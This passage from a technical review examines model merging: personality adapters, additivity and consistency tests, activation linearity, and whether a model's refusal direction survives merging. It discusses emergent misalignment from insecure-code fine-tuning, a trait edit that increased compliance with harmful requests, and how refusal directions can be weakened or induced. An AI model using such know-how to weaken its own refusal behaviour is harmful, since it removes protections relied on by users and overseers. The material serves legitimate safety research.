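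The weights reflect this difference in training. Each trait-raising adapter has a negative cosine similarity with its trait-lowering counterpart, while Sun and colleagues' opposite vectors have a positive one. Reversing an adapter's sign also had roughly the same effect as using its counterpart. How researchers build the parents seems to strongly affect whether a trait behaves like a dial.

In one combination, Baines and colleagues added a low-conscientiousness adapter and a high-extraversion adapter to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A language model judging the replies scored both traits nearly the same as when each adapter was used alone. The other three traits were harder to predict. *Persona Cartography* describes the effects of scaling adapters as largely monotone and the effects of combining them as approximately additive.

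The training method itself affected behaviour. Baines and colleagues trained a control adapter to leave all five traits unchanged, but Llama still apologised more often with it when a user wrongly corrected the model, almost as often as with the high-agreeableness adapter. A sweep between trait adapters should include a control like this, because an unrelated maths adapter wouldn't reproduce the side effects of character training.

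### The additivity test

An additivity test compares a combined merge with the sum of its single-trait effects. Let f be a trait score, W the original model, and a and b two updates. The single effects are

d_A = f(W + a) − f(W) and d_B = f(W + b) − f(W)

and the deviation from additivity is

e = f(W + a + b) − f(W) − (d_A + d_B)

If the score depends linearly on the weights, e is zero. In the second-order expansion used earlier, e is approximately a·Hb, because each update's own curvature cancels out. The test therefore measures only how the two updates interact. A sweep is also affected by each update's own curvature, so two parents can pass the additivity test and still depart from the straight line in a sweep.

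Suppose the toy network that multiplies its input by u·v has base weights (1, 1), and two updates each raise a different weight by 0.2. For an input of 1, each update alone raises the output by 0.2. Together they raise it by 1.2 × 1.2 − 1 = 0.44, so the deviation from the sum of their separate effects is 0.04.

*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) assumes that trait scores respond linearly to small changes in a model's internal activations. It derives from this that the combined effect of several personality edits is close to the sum of their separate effects. The assumption can fail for larger updates.

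The most direct test comes from an unsigned and unreviewed project on 134 trait adapters for Qwen3.5-4B. The project's *Additivity of the Big Five steering axes* reports that ten mixtures of Big Five directions deviated from the additive prediction by about 53% of the predicted effect, which was 2.5 times the noise in the judge's scores. Mixtures whose parts reinforced each other came close to the prediction, but those whose parts opposed each other did not.

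Some of that failure could come from the project's use of percentage errors. Suppose two updates change a score by +1.0 and +0.8, and their combination misses the prediction by 0.2. The error is 11% of the predicted 1.8. If the effects are +1.0 and −0.8, the same error is 100% of the predicted 0.2. Percentages make mixtures of opposing updates look worse even when the absolute errors are equal, so a fair comparison needs the errors in rating points.

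Norm-matching can cause another false failure. If two perpendicular updates of equal length are added and the result is scaled back to that length, each contributes only 71% of its original strength. A perfectly linear model would then fall 29% short of d_A + d_B. The project matched norms but states its prediction as the plain sum, so the rescaling could explain part of the deviation unless the code corrected for it.

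The project's results may also conflict less with *Persona Cartography* than they seem to. Baines and colleagues found that predictions were good for the two traits they had targeted and poorer for the other three, while the project counted errors across all five. The project also retrained the ten *Persona Cartography* adapters on Qwen3.5-4B. *Big Five factor adapters (Persona Cartography's own ten dials)* reports that each adapter moved its target trait in the right direction, and eight of the ten moved it more than any other trait.

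### What a model reports about itself and what it does

Most of these scores come from models describing themselves or talking in character, so they may predict little about what the models do in a task. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 instruction-tuned models personality questionnaires and tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game that measures risk-taking, a model is told that some of 32 cards carry penalties and chooses how many to turn over. In a test of sycophancy, it answers a moral dilemma and is then shown the same dilemma with a user's conflicting opinion.

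Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% matched the direction that psychologists find in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The largest Qwen model did better, with 82% of its associations in the human direction.

Han and colleagues then told the models to act as agreeable characters and tested which scores predicted whether a model had received the instruction. A rise of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness increased the log-odds that it had by 3.6 to 4.4, depending on the wording. The same rise in sycophancy changed the log-odds by between −0.05 and 0.32. The instruction changed how the models described themselves far more than how readily they gave in to a user.

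The weak associations may partly reflect the study's design. Han and colleagues fitted each model separately, so its traits varied only across prompts, temperatures and repeated answers, and a trait that hardly varies can't predict much. A sweep between an extraverted and an introverted parent would be a stronger test because it would vary the trait more widely. The human pattern is also a debatable standard, since a model's traits could reliably predict its behaviour without following that pattern.

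Changing weights may affect behaviour more than changing prompts. When Baines and colleagues raised neuroticism in Gemma-3-27B, it expressed more frustration over eight turns of an impossible puzzle, and lowering neuroticism made it calmer. Lowering agreeableness in Llama made it comply with more harmful requests. The training definition of agreeableness included concern for others as well as compliance, which may explain why the less agreeable model didn't refuse more often. A trait's name is therefore a poor guide to its effect on safety, which needs to be measured directly.

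The Qwen3.5-4B project compared questionnaires with blind judging of open answers. Across 100 adapters, questionnaire scores correlated with the judge's scores at 0.40 for extraversion and 0.32 for conscientiousness, but only 0.04 for openness and −0.15 for agreeableness (Personality in weight space, *Behaviour*). The judge's scores also have limits, because they cover replies to only 24 prompts and about 59% of the replies were cut off mid-sentence at the length limit.

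A researcher can calculate a merged model's effective coefficient separately from questionnaires, judged conversations and tasks. Suppose an equal merge of a cautious parent and a reckless one has an effective coefficient of 0.5 on a risk questionnaire and 0.1 in the card game. Its answers are halfway between its parents' answers, but its play is close to that of one parent. If each parent's answers match its play, the merge's mismatch is evidence against a consistent personality.

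### Models that agree with every statement

Acquiescence bias is the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate that this bias is about 10% in human surveys. It also describes an earlier study of language models that found no consistent pattern but used only 176 questions.

Questionnaires try to cancel this bias with reverse-keyed items, such as a statement about being reserved on an extraversion scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, the researcher subtracts the rating for such an item from 6. The bias cancels completely only if a trait has equally many items of both kinds. In the BFI, openness has eight ordinary items and two reversed ones. A model that rates every statement 4 would score

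(8 × 4 + 2 × 2) / 10 = 3.6

instead of the neutral 3. For agreeableness, with five ordinary and four reversed items, the same ratings give 3.1.

In a sweep, a tendency to agree with statements can look like a trait. If parent A agrees with everything and parent B doesn't, openness will seem to fall as α rises even if the parents are equally open. This is a real risk with small models. The unmodified Qwen3.5-4B gave the BFI's statements an average rating of 4.00 before reverse-scoring. The project's *Post draft (rewrite, 2026-09-08)* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.72 between the tendency to agree and the neuroticism score across its adapters. The BFI separated high-trait from low-trait adapters for only two of the five traits, while a benchmark of 1,600 questions about concrete scenarios did so for all five.

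Plotting the raw ratings of ordinary and reversed items separately at each coefficient helps distinguish a real change in extraversion from a change in acquiescence. The two sets of ratings move in opposite directions when extraversion changes and together when acquiescence changes.

### Moral susceptibility and robustness

Consistency also includes giving the same answer to a repeated question. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, measured this with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, whose 30 scored items cover care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They told each model to answer as each of 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and asked every question ten times per character at temperature 0.1.

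Let μ_pq be the average rating, from 0 to 5, that a model gives to question q as character p, and let σ_pq be the standard deviation of the repeated ratings. Moral robustness is

R = 1 / (average of σ_pq over all characters and questions)

For each question, τ_q is the standard deviation of μ_pq across characters. Moral susceptibility is

S = average of τ_q over all questions

A model has high robustness if it gives nearly the same answers each time it plays a given character, and high susceptibility if its answers depend strongly on which character it plays. The two measures resemble the split between variation within prompts and variation between prompts, with characters added.

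Across 15 models, robustness ranged from about 3.3 to 108, corresponding to typical standard deviations of 0.30 and 0.009 rating points. Model family explained 96% of the variation in log robustness. Susceptibility varied much less, from 0.66 to 1.04. Costa and colleagues infer that robustness comes mainly from the later stages of training and susceptibility from pretraining, although comparing finished models can't directly separate the effects of those stages.

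*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) applied both measures to models fine-tuned on insecure code. The study covered four model families and used copies trained on secure code as controls.

| Measure | Fine-tuned on secure code | Fine-tuned on insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in robustness | −60% | −75% |
| GPT-4o's ratings of 0 or 5 (19% before fine-tuning) | 48% | 73% |
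| Inconsistent answers that varied by two or more points, range across families | 29% to 33% | 49% to 74% |

Susceptibility rose by 70% on average after training on insecure code. This doesn't necessarily mean that the models portray characters in more detail, because more extreme ratings can also push the characters' averages apart. Costa and Vicente interpret the results as damage to the mechanism a model uses to tell characters apart. A general loss of ability is an unlikely explanation, because general knowledge didn't fall detectably and GPT-4o still followed a simple rating instruction perfectly. Training on harmful medical, financial and sports advice had smaller effects, raising susceptibility by only 4% to 16% in two Qwen models.

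Both studies measured ordinary or fine-tuned models, not merges. In the secure-code results, harmless fine-tuning alone removed more than half of the robustness. Any future test on merges therefore needs to compare the merged model with its parents, because comparing it with the base model alone would make damage from fine-tuning look like damage from merging.

### How to use these measures on a merge

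For a given character and question, an output mixture of parents A and B has the average rating

μ = (1 − α)·μ_A + α·μ_B

and the variance

σ² = (1 − α)·σ_A² + α·σ_B² + α(1 − α)·(μ_A − μ_B)²

The last term makes the mixture inconsistent wherever its parents disagree. Suppose both parents have a standard deviation of 0.1, so each has a robustness of 10, and their average ratings differ by 2 points on every question. At α = 0.5, the mixture has a standard deviation of √(0.01 + 0.25 × 4), or about 1.0, so its robustness is about 1. A merge with a single halfway disposition could keep a robustness of 10. Robustness can therefore distinguish a blend from an output mixture, which a sweep of averages can't do because the average rating is the same in both cases.

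A merge that switches between parents by question or character could also have a robustness of 10, so the ratings themselves need checking. If the parents answer 2 and 4, a blended model should mostly answer 3, while a switching model should sometimes answer 2 and sometimes 4.

Susceptibility needs a calculated baseline too. In an output mixture, each question has

τ² = (1 − α)²·τ_A² + α²·τ_B² + 2α(1 − α)·r·τ_A·τ_B

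where r is the correlation between the parents' average ratings across characters. If both parents have a τ of 0.8 and r is 0.5, an equal mixture has a τ of 0.69. Its susceptibility falls below that of both parents because they respond to characters differently, and not because either has lost the ability to portray them.

The temperature of 0.1 that Costa and colleagues used would be a poor choice for this comparison. Suppose a merge gives rating 2 a probability of 60% and rating 4 a probability of 40% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.1, it outputs rating 2 about 98% of the time and looks almost perfectly consistent. Costa and colleagues also describe reading the probability of each rating directly from the model's logits, which avoids this problem. Anyone who merges open models can do this for every character and question, without repeated sampling, and see whether the probabilities have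 one peak or two.

### Three parents whose preferences run in a circle

A more basic requirement for coherent values is that preferences don't go round in a circle. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Suppose three parents each meet this requirement but rank the options differently:

| Choice | Parent 1 (A, B, C) | Parent 2 (B, C, A) | Parent 3 (C, A, B) | Equal output mixture |
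|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A two times in three |
| B or C | B | B | C | B two times in three |
| C or A | A | C | C | C two times in three |

The equal output mixture prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Condorcet described the same paradox for majority voting in the eighteenth century. Circular preferences in a merged model are therefore compatible with the claim that it behaves as a mixture of its parents, but they count against the claim that it has a single coherent value system.

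An output mixture can't produce every circular pattern, though. A single ranking can satisfy at most two of the three preferences "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". So in a mixture of fixed rankings, the rates of these preferences add up to at most 2, whatever the parents' coefficients. The equal mixture reaches this limit. If a merge made each choice 80% of the time, the total would be 2.4, which no mixture of consistent parents could produce.

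The limit is tighter with only two parents. If each has a fixed ranking, the parent with the larger coefficient determines every majority preference, so the mixture's majority choices can't form a circle. At α = 0.5, the parents tie wherever they disagree. A clear circle in a merge of two consistent parents would therefore be evidence against both an output mixture and coherent values.

Averaging the parents' internal scores would give a different result from mixing their outputs. If each parent scores its favourite option 2, its second choice 1 and its last choice 0, every option averages 1. A merged model choosing by these averages would then pick each option half the time in every pair. Choice rates near 50% would therefore point to averaged scores, while rates near 67% would match the output mixture.

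Asking about all three pairs in one conversation can also help distinguish a system that picks a parent for each reply from one that keeps the same parent throughout. The first would give a circular set of answers one time in three, while the second never would. The questions should present each pair in both orders, since many models favour whichever option comes first. Researchers also need enough answers to rule out chance, because random answers would be circular a quarter of the time.

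### Paraphrases, languages and long conversations

A personality should also stay the same under changes that have nothing to do with the trait, such as rewording the questions. In a proposed test, every parent and merge would answer several paraphrases of each question, and the researcher would calculate an effective coefficient for each style of wording. Suppose an equal merge has an effective coefficient of 0.1 with formal questions and 0.9 with casual ones. Its average of 0.5 would exactly match an equal mixture, even though the merge answers mostly like one parent when the questions are formal and mostly like the other when they are casual.

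The straight-line baseline also has to come from the parents' scores in the language being tested. Sun and colleagues added personality vectors trained on English dialogues to Korean and Chinese versions of Llama. The high-extraversion vector raised the extraversion score from 3.15 to 4.44 in Korean and from 2.25 to 3.75 in Chinese, while the low-extraversion vector barely lowered it, to 3.00 and 2.13. A merge of the two parents that seemed balanced in English could therefore lean towards the extraverted parent in Korean. That wouldn't by itself show that merging had made the personality inconsistent, because the parents' personalities carry over unequally from English.

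An induced personality can fade over a long conversation. Baines and colleagues tracked openness in Llama over 15 turns, with 20 conversations in each condition. A system prompt lowered openness at first, but the model drifted back towards its usual level. An adapter kept openness low throughout. This is encouraging for merges, which also change weights instead of relying on an instruction that gets further back as the conversation grows, but nobody appears to have repeated the test on a merge of two opposed parents.

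Such a test would compare the merge with its parents turn by turn. If one parent's extraversion falls from 4.5 to 4.0 during a conversation and the other's stays at 2.0, the straight-line baseline for an equal merge falls from 3.25 to 3.0. A drop of that size in the merge would be inherited from the parents. The test would also need to look at individual conversations as well as the average, because a merge could stay at 3.0 overall while half of its conversations drifted towards one parent and half towards the other.

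## Are the merged model's internal representations a mixture of its parents'?

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. For every token, each layer receives a list of numbers, called activations or features, updates them, and passes them on. The last layer's activations determine the probability of each possible next token. A merged model has the same layers as its parents, so a researcher can run all three on the same text and compare their activations number by number.

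### Cross-task linearity

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm*, found that a merged model's activations are often close to the weighted average of its parents' activations. They call this property cross-task linearity. If h_ℓ stands for the activations at layer ℓ, it means that

h_ℓ(M(α)) ≈ (1 − α)·h_ℓ(A) + α·h_ℓ(B)

at every layer and for every coefficient from 0 to 1. Linear mode connectivity, by contrast, concerns only the loss. Cross-task linearity can hold where linear mode connectivity fails, because models fine-tuned on different tasks may have very different losses on either task.

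Zhou and colleagues compared the merged model's activations with the average of the parents' activations, checking direction and length separately. For direction, they computed the cosine between the two, which was close to 1 and higher than the cosine between the parents' activations. For length, they measured how far the merged activations extend along the direction of the average and divided this by the average's length. The ratios clustered around 1, as the formula predicts.

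They also tested whether a network can use averaged activations. In an image model, they replaced the base model's activations at the ninth block with the average of two specialists' activations, then ran the remaining layers. The resulting model could do both specialists' tasks.

Most of this evidence comes from image models. Zhou and colleagues used a small network for handwritten digits, a ResNet-18 for photographs and several vision transformers. Their only language models were versions of T5, and they left a thorough study of large language models to later work. In *SyMerge*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) assume cross-task linearity in a proof and report that it held robustly in their setting, but their main experiments also used image models.

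*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (Zhu, 2026) tested merges of LoRA adapters for a more recent language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The adapters covered six tasks, including maths, code and safety, and the cosines were between 0.93 and 0.98.

Cross-task linearity seems to depend on the shared base. When Zhou and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18 for longer before fine-tuning it, the merged model's activations came closer to the average of the parents' activations. The similarity of the two fine-tuning tasks made little difference. If this carries over to language models, parents with opposite dispositions could satisfy it as well as similar parents do.

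They also derive an upper limit on the error. Like the earlier limit on the loss barrier, it grows with the curvature and with the square of the distance between the parents' weights.

Even perfect linearity wouldn't make a merged model an output mixture. If the formula held exactly up to the logits, merging would be the same as averaging the parents' logits. That can make a word far less likely than it would be in an output mixture, as the earlier example with two possible words showed.

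### Why a high cosine can mislead

Suppose the activations are 100 units long and the parents' activations differ by 5 units. The merged model misses their average by 2 units, at right angles to it. The cosine with the average is then

1 / √(1 + 0.02²) = 0.9998

which looks almost perfect. But the error is 2/5, or 40%, of the gap between the parents.

The cosine is high because both vectors consist mostly of what the models share, just as the weights of two close fine-tunes consist mostly of the base weights. A better measure divides the error by the gap between the parents:

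E = ‖h(M) − (1 − α)·h(A) − α·h(B)‖ / ‖h(B) − h(A)‖

It helps to report the merged model's position between the parents as well:

t = (h(M) − h(A))·(h(B) − h(A)) / ‖h(B) − h(A)‖²

This is an effective coefficient for activations, with t = 0 at parent A and t = 1 at parent B. For an equal merge, the measures compare as follows:

| Merged model's activations | Cosine with the average | Relative error, E | Position, t |
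|---|---|---|---|
| Exact average | 1 | 0% | 0.5 |
| Average plus a perpendicular error of 2 units | 0.9998 | 40% | 0.5 |
| Copy of parent A | 0.9997 | 50% | 0 |

The cosine is nearly the same for an exact average of the parents as for a copy of one parent, so a merge completely dominated by one parent could still score above 0.999.

Zhou and colleagues' comparison with the parents' own cosine partly solves this problem, but it is easy to misread because, for small angles, one minus the cosine (the cosine distance) grows with the square of the error. In the example, the cosine distance is 0.0002 between the merged model and the average and 0.00125 between the parents. The ratio is 16%, and its square root gives the relative error of 40%. If all the activations have similar lengths, a merged model whose cosine distance from the average is a tenth of the parents' distance still misses the average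 by about 32% of the gap between the parents.

The cosines of 0.93 to 0.98 for Qwen also need careful interpretation. A cosine of 0.98 implies an error of at least 20% of the activations' length, yet Zhu elsewhere reports that the activations depart from additivity by 1.5% to 14% of their length. The two sets of figures probably come from different layers, adapter pairs or vectors. Neither set is measured relative to the gap between the parents, so neither shows how closely the merges approximate an average.

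The relative error for a prompt can be huge if the parents barely differ on it, so it is safer to add up the errors over all prompts and divide by the sum of the gaps between the parents. Rounding can also distort the result, because the calculation subtracts nearly equal numbers. Zhu found that rounding error made up 75% to 90% of one such difference when computed in a 16-bit format, and repeated the measurement in 32-bit.

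### Representation bias

Other research stresses how far merged models' activations are from those of their parents. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery for Multi-Task Model Merging*, merged eight image classifiers and compared the result with each specialist on that specialist's own test images. They define representation bias as the average absolute difference between the two models' features just before the final classification step:

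d = ‖Z_merged − Z_specialist‖₁ / (k·N)

Here Z holds k feature values for each of N images, and ‖·‖₁ sums the absolute differences. This bias appeared on all eight tasks and in three sizes of vision transformer.

Merging methods with less bias were more accurate. With the smallest model, accuracy rose from 65.8% for plain averaging to 69.1% for task arithmetic and 80.1% for AdaMerging, which tunes the merge coefficients on unlabelled test images. The bias fell in the same order.

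Representation bias doesn't contradict cross-task linearity, because it compares the merged model with one parent, while cross-task linearity compares it with the average of its parents. An exact average of two parents is half the gap away from each of them, so linearity itself predicts a bias. With more parents, the predicted bias can be larger. Suppose eight specialists move the base model's features by the same distance in perpendicular directions. Their exact average is then √(7/8) ≈ 94% as far from each specialist as the base model is.

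Representation bias is evidence against a mixture only if it is larger than the bias of the specialists' averaged features. A proposed check would average the specialists' features for each image, measure the distance from that average to each specialist's features, and subtract that distance from the merged model's bias.

Yang and colleagues also tried to correct the bias by training a small module for each task that moves the merged model's features towards the specialist's. Jung and colleagues list an accuracy of 87.5% for AdaMerging with this correction, compared with 80.1% without it and 90.5% for the specialists. This supports the idea that the bias lowers accuracy. However, the modules add parameters, are trained using the specialists and are specific to each task, so the corrected system is no longer a plain merge.

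### Following the right specialist for each input

In *SE-Merging*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report a pattern that looks more like switching than mixing. They merged eight image specialists by adding 0.3 times each task vector to the base model. For each test image, they compared the merged model's activations with those of each specialist, whose task vector was also scaled by 0.3. In the deepest layers, the closest specialist was nearly always the one trained on that kind of image.

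They conclude that a merged model recognises which task an input belongs to and adapts to the corresponding specialist. But perfectly additive activations would produce the same result. Suppose the scaled car specialist moves the features of a car photograph by 10 units, and the scaled scenery specialist moves them by 1 unit. If a merge adds both changes, its features are 1 unit from the car specialist's and 10 units from the scenery specialist's. The merge appears to have adapted to the car specialist, although it added both changes in the same way.

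An ordinary equal average of two full-strength parents gives a cleaner test. If its activations are exactly linear, they are equally far from both parents' activations on every input. Activations close to A's on some inputs and close to B's on others would therefore be evidence of switching.

Chen and colleagues also show that the merged model's features form a separate cluster for each task. This is weak evidence that merging created the separation, since digits and satellite photographs look so different that the base model probably separates them too. Tests of disposition are harder than tests on image tasks because a blunt parent and a flattering one answer the same prompts differently, so both parents' updates are likely to matter on every prompt.

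### Linguistic information above both parents

Sigrist and Waldis compared behaviour and internals directly in *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*. They merged the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with either its maths or its coding version, using linear merging, SLERP, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE-TIES. They tested behaviour on five benchmarks of reasoning, maths and knowledge. They examined internals with probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a property of a text from a model's activations. The more than 160 probing tasks covered word structure (morphology), sentence structure (syntax), meaning, reasoning and discourse.

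On the benchmarks, the merged models mostly scored between their parents, although TIES and DARE-TIES merges often scored below both. The probes gave different results, especially for morphology and syntax. Nearly all merges of the instruction-tuned and maths models encoded more information about these than either parent did. The gains were less consistent in merges with the coding model.

These gains could occur even if the merged model's activations were an exact average of its parents'. Suppose both parents represent singular nouns as −1 and plural nouns as +1 along some direction, with noise of standard deviation 1. A probe on either parent is then right 84% of the time. If the parents' noise is independent, averaging their activations keeps the signal at ±1 and reduces the noise to 0.71, and the probe is right 92% of the time. In practice, two fine-tunes of one base would share much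 of their noise, so the gain would be smaller. The parents may also encode partly different information, which is the explanation Sigrist and Waldis prefer.

They describe the relation between the benchmark and probe rankings as weak, but they report Pearson correlations, which compare scores rather than ranks. The strongest correlations, for morphology and syntax, range from 0.14 to 0.33. At 0.33, one measure accounts for about 11% of the variation in the other. If each of the ten merges and the four original models counts as one observation, the 95% interval around 0.33 runs from about −0.24 to 0.73, so the data don't rule out a strong relation.

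A probe also measures only whether a property can be read from the activations, not whether the model uses that property to generate text. Sigrist and Waldis probed only the last layer, so their results don't show where in the network the extra information arises.

### Removing the part that doesn't add up

To find out whether departures from linearity cause bad behaviour, a researcher has to remove them and see what changes. Zhu did this in a preprint from August 2026, after writing down 81 predictions before collecting the relevant data. The experiments apply the additivity test to activations. For a layer ℓ, the non-additive part is

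I_ℓ = h_ℓ(W + a + b) − h_ℓ(W + a) − h_ℓ(W + b) + h_ℓ(W)

Subtracting I_ℓ from the merged model's activations makes them exactly additive at layer ℓ. These merges add the updates instead of averaging them, so the experiments test additivity rather than linear interpolation between two parents.

For a merge of the code and safety adapters, Zhu predicted the next-token probabilities by adding the adapters' effects on the logits, then compared them with the merged model's actual probabilities. Removing I_ℓ from the activations reduced the mismatch by about 19% on average. Changing the activations by the same amount in other directions didn't reduce the mismatch and often increased it.

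After an edit at layer 8 of 28, the later layers rebuilt the non-additive part to 99% of its original length, in nearly the same direction. After an edit at layer 20, they rebuilt it to 84%. The later layers still contain both updates, so they recreate the interaction as they process the text.

Removing the non-additive part brought the merged model's probabilities closer to the additive prediction, but it didn't consistently make the model behave more like a specialist. Zhu tested this by measuring the probability the merged model assigned to a specialist's replies.

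This merge already worked well, so it had little damage to repair. Zhu therefore added six adapters at 1.5 times their normal strength to create a merge that failed. On a set of code tasks, the single adapters had scored 0.89 to 0.92, but the merges scored 0.40, 0.19 and 0.67 with three training seeds. Removing the non-additive part late in the network left all three scores unchanged. Adding a second copy of that part instead lowered the first score from 0.40 to zero, so an edit at that point could affect the replies.

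These edits changed the activations only at the last token of the prompt. When Zhu made the activations additive at every token, including those of the reply, the scores were still only 0.25 to 0.39. In a 7-billion-parameter model with three adapters at double strength, editing the activations at the last prompt token recovered at most 4% of the lost performance.

Zhu concludes that the combined individual updates cause the collapse and that the non-additive part accompanies it without causing it. One result fits this conclusion less well: removing only a quarter of the non-additive part at every token raised the code score with all three seeds, by 0.24, 0.10 and 0.01, though it also made the specialist's replies less probable.

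The failed merge is also far from a mixture. Its six coefficients add up to 9 instead of 1, so even perfectly additive activations would be far outside the parents' range. The experiment shows that additive activations don't guarantee a working model, but departures from linearity could still do harm in an ordinary average of two parents.

### Which measures identify the better merge?

Zhu also tested whether three common measures of interference can rank merging methods. The first, R, is the mismatch between the merged model's token probabilities and the additive prediction, divided by the difference between the merged model's and the base model's probabilities. The other two use activations: one is the merged model's distance from the specialists, as in representation bias, and the other is the size of the non-additive part relative to the merge's total change from the base model. The table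 gives averages for the failed merges of six adapters. "Trimming only" means the first step of TIES without the other two steps.

| Method | Code score | Distance from specialists | Non-additive part of activations | Output-side measure, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIES | 0.84 | 26.7 | 2.00 | 0.93 |
| Trimming only | 0.73 | 31.2 | 2.22 | 0.77 |
| Task arithmetic | 0.42 | 38.1 | 2.33 | 0.64 |
| DARE | 0.18 | 44.7 | 2.37 | 0.68 |

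TIES is the best of the four methods but has the highest R, whereas a measure of harmful interference would be lowest for the best method. This is partly because each method has its own additive prediction. When Zhu used the same prediction for all four, their R values differed by at most 0.015, so R still didn't identify the better merges. Both activation measures rank the methods in the right order.

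The case against R is weaker in the larger model, where R ranked the methods correctly in seven of nine conditions and became uninformative only in the most damaged merges. The success of the activation measures was also shown on only four methods. Four methods have 24 possible orders, so a random ranking would be correct one time in 24, and repeating the test with new seeds doesn't add methods. Distance from the specialists may also work mainly because it detects merges that have moved too far, which trimming helps to prevent.

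R and the relative error E can also fall because their denominators grow. Putting the prompts in an instruction template cut R to about a twentieth of its value, mostly because the denominator grew about thirteenfold while the mismatch didn't shrink. A prompt format that makes the parents' activations differ more will lower E even if the merged model misses their average by the same amount. Researchers should therefore report the error and the gap between the parents' activations, as well as the ratio of the two.

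### From activations to behaviour

A small relative error doesn't guarantee intermediate behaviour, because the direction of the error matters. Suppose the parents' activations differ by 10 units, mostly because of their writing styles, and by only 1 unit along the direction that controls refusal. An equal merge's activations are 1 unit from the parents' average, a relative error of 10%. If the whole error lies along the refusal direction and points towards parent B, the merge is 0.5 units beyond parent B in that direction. If none of the error lies along the refusal direction, the merge's tendency to refuse may be exactly halfway between its parents'.

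A large error can also be harmless. In the failed merges of six adapters, Zhu removed the non-additive part late in the network, which was about twice as long as the activations, and none of the code scores changed. The number of surviving attention heads was a similarly poor predictor of behaviour in the refusal and grading merges.

Comparing activations is more useful for detecting switching. A model computes essentially the same activations each time it processes a given text, and randomness enters only when it samples a token. So an intermediate position t at the end of the prompt could come from a model that always writes a reply halfway between the parents', or from one that writes like A in half its replies and like B in the rest. A proposed test would record t at every token of many replies to the same prompt. If t drifted towards 0 in some replies and towards 1 in others, the model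 would be shifting towards one parent as it wrote each reply.

A researcher could test whether departures from linearity affect a particular trait by running both parents and their merge on the same text, replacing the merge's activations with the weighted average of the parents' activations, and measuring the trait again. No change would mean that the departures don't affect that trait, even if E is large. The researcher would have to replace activations at every token, and in late layers as well as early ones, because the remaining layers would otherwise restore much of what the replacement removed.

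## Does the refusal direction survive a merge?

Researchers who study refusal can narrow the comparison of activations to a single direction. The refusal direction is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests. At layer ℓ, and at a fixed token position near the end of the prompt, it is

r_ℓ = (average of h_ℓ over harmful requests) − (average of h_ℓ over harmless requests)

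The refusal direction is the vector from a model's typical internal state for a harmless request to its typical state for a harmful one. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied it in 13 open models, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Experiments show that the direction causally affects refusal.

No published study appears to have measured the refusal direction across a merge sweep. The closest evidence comes from models undergoing further training and from related fine-tunes, so the merge tests described here are proposals.

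### One direction or several?

Arditi and colleagues concluded that one direction controls refusal, but later work found more. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes two of these findings. Wollschläger and colleagues found "concept cones", families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, the first at the end of the user's instruction and the second at the tokens that follow it. *HARC* (2026) reports that the angle between these two directions varies with depth, and that in Llama-3.1-8B they diverge most in the late layers.

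The refusal direction also varies with the reason for refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals, some of which had nothing to do with safety. The sets had distinct directions, but steering along any of them had much the same effect. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that a single direction separates refusal from general ability less cleanly in models that reason before they answer than in ordinary chat models.

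A model can have several refusal directions that don't contribute equally. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) accepts that refusal involves several features but found that, in four ordinary chat models, it still depended heavily on one. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) describes some refusal features as backups that activate when others are missing. Part of the dispute is therefore about two different questions: how many directions can trigger a refusal, and how many a model normally relies on.

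If only one direction triggers refusal, a merged direction that has rotated away from it should lose some of its effect. But if every direction in a cone triggers refusal, averaging the parents' directions should preserve the effect, because a cone contains every positive weighted average of the directions in it. This assumes that both parents' directions lie in the same cone and that merging leaves the cone intact.

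### Three ways for a direction to survive

A refusal direction could "survive" a merge in three senses, each with its own test:

1. Angle: does the merged model's direction point the same way as each parent's? The measure is the cosine between them.
2. Separation: do harmful requests still score higher along the direction than harmless ones? The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one. Chance gives 0.5.
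3. Induction: does adding the direction to the merged model's activations still make it refuse harmless requests?

A merge can pass the angle test and still stop refusing. Suppose a parent refuses a request whenever its activation along the direction exceeds 5. The table compares this parent with three merges whose directions all have a cosine of exactly 1 with the parent's:

| Model | Average harmless request | Average harmful request | Length of direction | Refusal threshold |
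|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 2 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Merge with a smaller contrast | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Merge with a shared shift | −2 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Merge with a higher threshold | 2 | 8 | 6 | 9 |

None of the merges refuses the average harmful request. In the merge with a smaller contrast, the refusal vector is shorter, which cosine similarity can't detect. In the merge with a shared shift, the averages for both kinds of request have moved down by 4, so subtracting one from the other cancels the change. In the merge with a higher threshold, the activations are the same as the parent's, but the later layers need a stronger signal to produce a refusal. If the requests in each group score close to their average, all three merges also pass the separation test.

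The induction test does better, but its result depends on how much of the direction the researcher adds. Adding the full vector moves the average harmless request to the average harmful request's position, which is 8 in the parent and 4, 4 and 8 in the merges. At that strength, the parent refuses but the merges don't. Adding twice the vector moves the merges' harmless requests to 7, 10 and 14, and all three merges refuse. A researcher should test several strengths and report how much of the vector is needed to trigger refusal.

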